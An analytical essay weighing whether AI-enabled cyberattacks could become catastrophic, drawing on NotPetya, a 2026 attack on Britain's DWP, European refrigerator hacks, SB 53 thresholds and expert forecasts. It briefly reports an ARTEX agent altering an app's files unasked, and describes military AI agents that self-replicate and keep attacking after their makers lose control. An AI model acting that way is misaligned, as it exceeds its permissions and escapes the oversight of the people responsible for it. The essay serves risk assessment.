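NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack on record, did not involve AI. In June 2017 hackers planted it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It copied itself between computers using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. Within hours it had spread to other countries through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

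The British government says that AI played a part in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took online services offline as a precaution on the evening of 26 November 2026, and the state pension, disability benefit and Universal Credit sites all went down. *DWP cyber attack* (Kelly, 2026) reported the next morning that the department was working with the NCSC.

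Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people receive, came back online six days later, on 2 December, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. New claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or at a Jobcentre. Head Topics' *DWP Systems Restore After AI Cyber Attack on Universal Credit* reports that the state pension and child maintenance sites are also back online, though its dates are muddled.

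The department kept making its regular payments throughout, about 2.5 million a day worth £1.3 billion. It put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines and said it had no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data.

The government has published very little about AI's part in the attack. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this. Ministers have not named a suspect, said which agency made the assessment, or explained whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against mistaking the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding. Speed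 alone is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can also act within seconds, as one probably did in the ConnectWise case.

In October, hackers broke into internet-connected refrigeration controllers at hundreds of shops in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that they attacked again in at least eight countries on the night of 1 November. The Irish chain SuperValu removed food from 13 shops, and a Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Some controllers showed a setting of 50°C, although Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* (2026) notes that this does not prove that the food got that warm.

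The total cost was in the millions, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). The French controllers were connected directly to the internet with default passwords, and many of the affected models no longer received updates. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that "this wasn't an AI attack".

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

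California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It counts only certain kinds of incident, including cyberattacks that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

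The table applies the law to the three attacks and to the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. That attack stopped production for about five weeks and directly cost the company more than $260 million, according to Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the whole economy, including suppliers, at £1.9 billion.

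| Attack | Harm | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion? | Would it meet the whole definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes | No, because no AI model took part |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) | Only if lost business counts as property loss | No known role for AI |
| Supermarket refrigerators, 2026 | Millions of euros | No | No |
| DWP, 2026 | Sites offline for about a week, no published cost | No, on present evidence | No |

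The condition about human oversight excludes many attacks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved each escalation, so the attack would probably have fallen outside the definition even if it had cost billions. A court would find it harder to decide the case of the ARTEX operators who set a goal and then only asked about progress.

Other thresholds are much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use a definition of catastrophe by the legal scholar Richard Posner,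 who places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. NotPetya, which did not use AI, caused ten times the damage threshold in California's law, so an attack with AI could plausibly do the same. But NotPetya caused only a tenth of the financial damage threshold in the expert survey, and no cyberattack has come close to killing a million people.

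### The catastrophe argument

The argument for a catastrophe combines four claims:

1. AI makes severe attacks possible for more people, or makes them faster.
2. Some of these attacks reach systems on which lives depend.
3. Defence and recovery fail to contain them.
4. The resulting harm is catastrophic, either directly or because it leads to the use of weapons, a nuclear crisis or a war.

All four conditions have to hold for the same attack, so a catastrophe by this route can be no more likely than the least likely condition.

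### Does AI make severe attacks easier?

The evidence that AI helps attackers is strong. One operator using ARTEX could pursue hundreds of targets, and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened test network in every attempt. Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that AI tools could already handle every stage of an intrusion almost independently except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use the access and then acts. They thought the remaining difficulty was joining the tools together, which is much of what a framework such as ARTEX does.

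So far, AI has mostly increased the number of ordinary attacks. None of the AI use that the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

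Severe incidents also became less common. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Nearly half of the incidents the NCSC handled in the earlier year were nationally significant, which Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) called a record. If AI were already making severe attacks much easier, the number would probably have risen.

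These figures end just before the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in September, so they may already be out of date. A severe attack also doesn't need new techniques. NotPetya used stolen passwords and a flaw that already had a patch, and it did $10 billion of damage.

NotPetya, however, was the work of a capable state. It is uncertain whether a small group with cheap agents could do the same, particularly against industrial equipment, which differs from site to site. The OpenAI model that Dragos tested coped well with a power plant only in a simulation. AI has clearly made common attacks cheaper, but the evidence that it has made the worst attacks easier comes mostly from tests.

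### Do the attacks reach systems on which lives depend?

Attackers already reach such systems fairly often. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about 75 per cent of them, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid, and Britain and EU members blamed Russia's security service, the FSB. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

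Cyberattacks on hospitals have almost certainly killed people. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 American hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That is close to California's threshold of 50 deaths, which applies to a single incident, but these deaths came from many separate attacks.

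Attackers who get into an infrastructure company's network do not necessarily control its machinery, and many of the NCSC's 200 incidents may have involved only office computers. The attackers best able to cause mass deaths also have reasons not to. States expect retaliation, while criminals want victims who can pay and want to avoid a manhunt. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

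Dubber and Lazar think states have a motive to build the capability anyway, because a credible threat to electricity, fuel and water is a powerful means of coercion. A small state that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. They expect states to field such agents before fully testing them.

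Restraint also fails if attackers cause more harm than they intend. NotPetya's makers were attacking Ukraine but also hit companies around the world, and the criminals behind the Synnovis attack wanted a ransom. AI agents add another source of accidents because they may do things their operator did not ask for, as one ARTEX agent did when it altered an app's files.

Nobody has claimed responsibility for the refrigerator hacks, and there are no reports of a ransom demand. Outlook India reported that Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told the Guardian the most likely explanations were a state demonstrating its abilities or a lone hacker with personal motives. If it was a lone hacker, then some people are willing to damage essential supplies for no obvious gain, and AI could give them better tools.

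### Would defence and recovery fail?

The best-known case against expecting AI-enabled cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is largely futile, because a model often can't tell from a request what someone will do with the result. The main defences, in their view, should therefore be elsewhere, such as in email filters and secure software. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, over restricting access to AI, because restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

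The DWP attack supports them in part. Burnham said the department had followed a well-rehearsed plan, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. People lost access to websites but still received their payments and could phone the department. A week without payments would have held up about £9 billion, much of it owed to people with few savings. Without a forensic account, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the defence protected the payments or the attackers never got near the payment systems.

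The refrigerator hacks are evidence against relying on downstream defences. France's cybersecurity agency published an alert on 12 October, three weeks before the second wave, but hackers still got into similar equipment in other countries. The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a reason for calm, can make this problem worse, because criminals can adopt new tools faster than grocers or hospitals can change their systems.

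The attacks so far have also left most of the economy working, so the victims could get help from others. Chatham House warns of a "cascading cyber crisis", in which connected attacks spread rapidly across sectors. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Engineers had a fix within hours, but many organisations took days to apply it by hand, and in a deliberate attack the attacker would also try to block the repair.

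Recovery can also depend on luck. Maersk lost almost every copy of the data that controlled who could log in to its network, but found a surviving one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the computer holding it before NotPetya could reach it. Physical damage would be worse, since a large grid transformer can take more than a year to replace.

Dubber and Lazar describe a failure that would be even harder to contain. A military AI agent could copy itself across many computers, keep several lines of communication open, and continue attacking after its makers had lost control of it. They contrast this with a rogue drone, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. This would be loss of control rather than misuse, although a state would have deliberately built the agent to attack.

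However, the most capable models need expensive hardware, and its owners can switch it off once they notice a model running on it. A smaller model could hide on many more machines but would probably be less capable. An agent that spread through several mutually hostile countries at once would be the hardest to remove, because their governments would have to cooperate during a crisis.

Defence and recovery have worked well enough against attacks on one organisation or one kind of equipment. A long failure across a whole country is possible, but would probably require either the compromise of very widely used software or a deliberate attack on several sectors. This is the most uncertain part of the argument, and a modest change of opinion here alters the final estimate the most.

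### Would the harm be catastrophic?

A very large cyberattack could directly cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, for instance by destroying data at many banks and manufacturers at once. Killing a million people with a cyberattack would be much harder. The attack would have to cut off power, water or medical care over a wide area for weeks, despite repairs, generators and help from other countries.

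In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers cyberwarfare unlikely to threaten humanity's existence on its own, because even the most damaging attacks would fall far short of causing extinction. But a cyberattack could give the attacker access to something more dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, autonomous weapons or information for making a bioweapon. Most of the existential risk from cyberweapons would then be part of the risk from those other weapons. This seems right, and it means that any estimate of the existential risk from cyberattacks depends on how well such weapons and information are protected.

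Each of these routes has barriers that hacking does not remove. Someone who steals the design of a pathogen must still make it, and nearly all the novices in the laboratory trial failed at much simpler work. Nuclear states also say that people will decide whether to launch. These barriers are weaker against a state with its own laboratories or an attacker who feeds false information to the people deciding on a launch.

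A cyberattack could perhaps most plausibly cause mass deaths by starting or worsening a war, since it would not need to kill many people itself. Past cases are reassuring. Western governments answered NotPetya with accusations and sanctions, and the attack on Poland's grid did not lead to a war either. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, but its members have never invoked the clause for one. However, none of these attacks killed large numbers of people, so they don't establish how a government would respond to one that did.

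80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-three chance of a war between great powers before 2050. A cyberattack could be more dangerous during a crisis between such powers, because a government that would calmly investigate a blackout in peacetime might mistake it for the start of an invasion. But AI could also make such a crisis safer. 80,000 Hours suggests that better detection of missile launches might prevent false alarms like the one in 1983 that nearly caused a nuclear war.

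### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks and could change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasons. One of the risks was the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from this risk by late 2030 at more than 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it.

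That figure is a poor guide to cyberattacks because the category also includes bioweapons and autonomous weapons. Catastrophe could also mean different things, for example more than $100 billion in losses or global democratic collapse. An expert thinking of financial losses and one thinking of a million deaths could give the same answer for different reasons. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of belief rather than real-world frequencies.

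Combining the panel's estimates also suggests that they are too high. With practical mitigations, the experts put five of the 24 risks above 10 per cent and the other 19 above 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than 1 − (0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹), or about 78 per cent. The estimates imply a lower figure than this because the categories overlap, so a single bioweapon attack could count under several of them. Still, few people plan their lives as if a disaster on this scale were likely by 2030, and experts who consider risks one at a time may not notice the combined probability their estimates imply.

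For all four claims of the catastrophe argument to have a 10 per cent chance of being true together, each would need a probability of about 56 per cent on average, given the ones before it (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1). If the claim about AI helping attackers is 95 per cent likely, the other three still need about 47 per cent each. That seems too high for a cyberattack that kills a million people within five years, since no documented cyberattack has yet killed even fifty. It is more plausible for one that causes $100 billion in losses. The survey's figure could still be reasonable for the whole category, because someone could use AI to make a weapon without any cyberattack.

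### What the NCSC forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's *State of the Cyber Nation* report of 3 November 2026 concerns a much smaller event. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, the report considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature by 2028 in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, which includes power stations, airports and hospitals. British intelligence assessments normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent.

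The forecast is less alarming than it may sound, because it doesn't specify an amount of harm. Criminals have already attacked British infrastructure with ransomware, as in the Synnovis case, so the main new element in the forecast is the use of AI. The forecast would come true if a gang used AI-powered malware to lock a hospital's payroll computers, even if no patient was endangered. The title of the NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), refers more broadly to "AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

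The NCSC judged in June that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The June and November forecasts cover different events, so the stronger wording in November does not necessarily mean that the NCSC had become more worried. The June forecast is arguably more worrying, because it describes attacks on many systems.

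These judgements can be hard to check. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* reports that in 2025 the NCSC considered a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027. In November 2026 Google linked an automated framework to attacks on French websites, but whether this disproves the forecast depends on whether those attacks were "advanced". A forecast that named the systems affected and the length of the outage would be easier to check.

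### What evidence would change the estimate

The DWP investigation could be informative if the government publishes its findings. If an AI agent found its own way through a well-defended network, there would be more reason to worry, because it would show that what GPT-6.2 Astra did in a test can also happen in a real attack. If the attackers used a stolen password and an ordinary script, the case would provide little evidence about AI, regardless of what the prime minister told MPs.

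Evidence about physical systems would matter even more. The estimate should rise considerably if an AI-run attack changed how a real power or water plant worked, or if models could do so repeatedly in realistic simulations while engineers tried to stop them. Repeated failures in such tests would be a good reason to lower it, if the testers used the strongest models and gave them enough time.

The severity of attacks is a more useful measure than their number. If AI-assisted attacks multiply over the next year while nationally significant incidents stay near 80, AI is mostly adding attacks that defenders can handle. A rise in both would be much more serious, especially if victims also took longer to recover.

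The absence of a catastrophe so far is only mildly reassuring. Suppose that 200 incidents affecting infrastructure each had the same independent chance of causing mass deaths, and none did. That result would be reasonably unsurprising for any chance up to about 1.5 per cent, because (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ is roughly 5 per cent. A record of 200 incidents is therefore too short to distinguish a danger of one in a hundred from one in a million. A longer record would narrow the range, but it would consist mostly of attacks by people without today's AI.

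Near misses can fill some of this gap. Investigators would learn more about the chance of a catastrophe by working out what stopped the attack on Poland's grid, and whether an AI agent could have got past it, than by studying another thousand password thefts.
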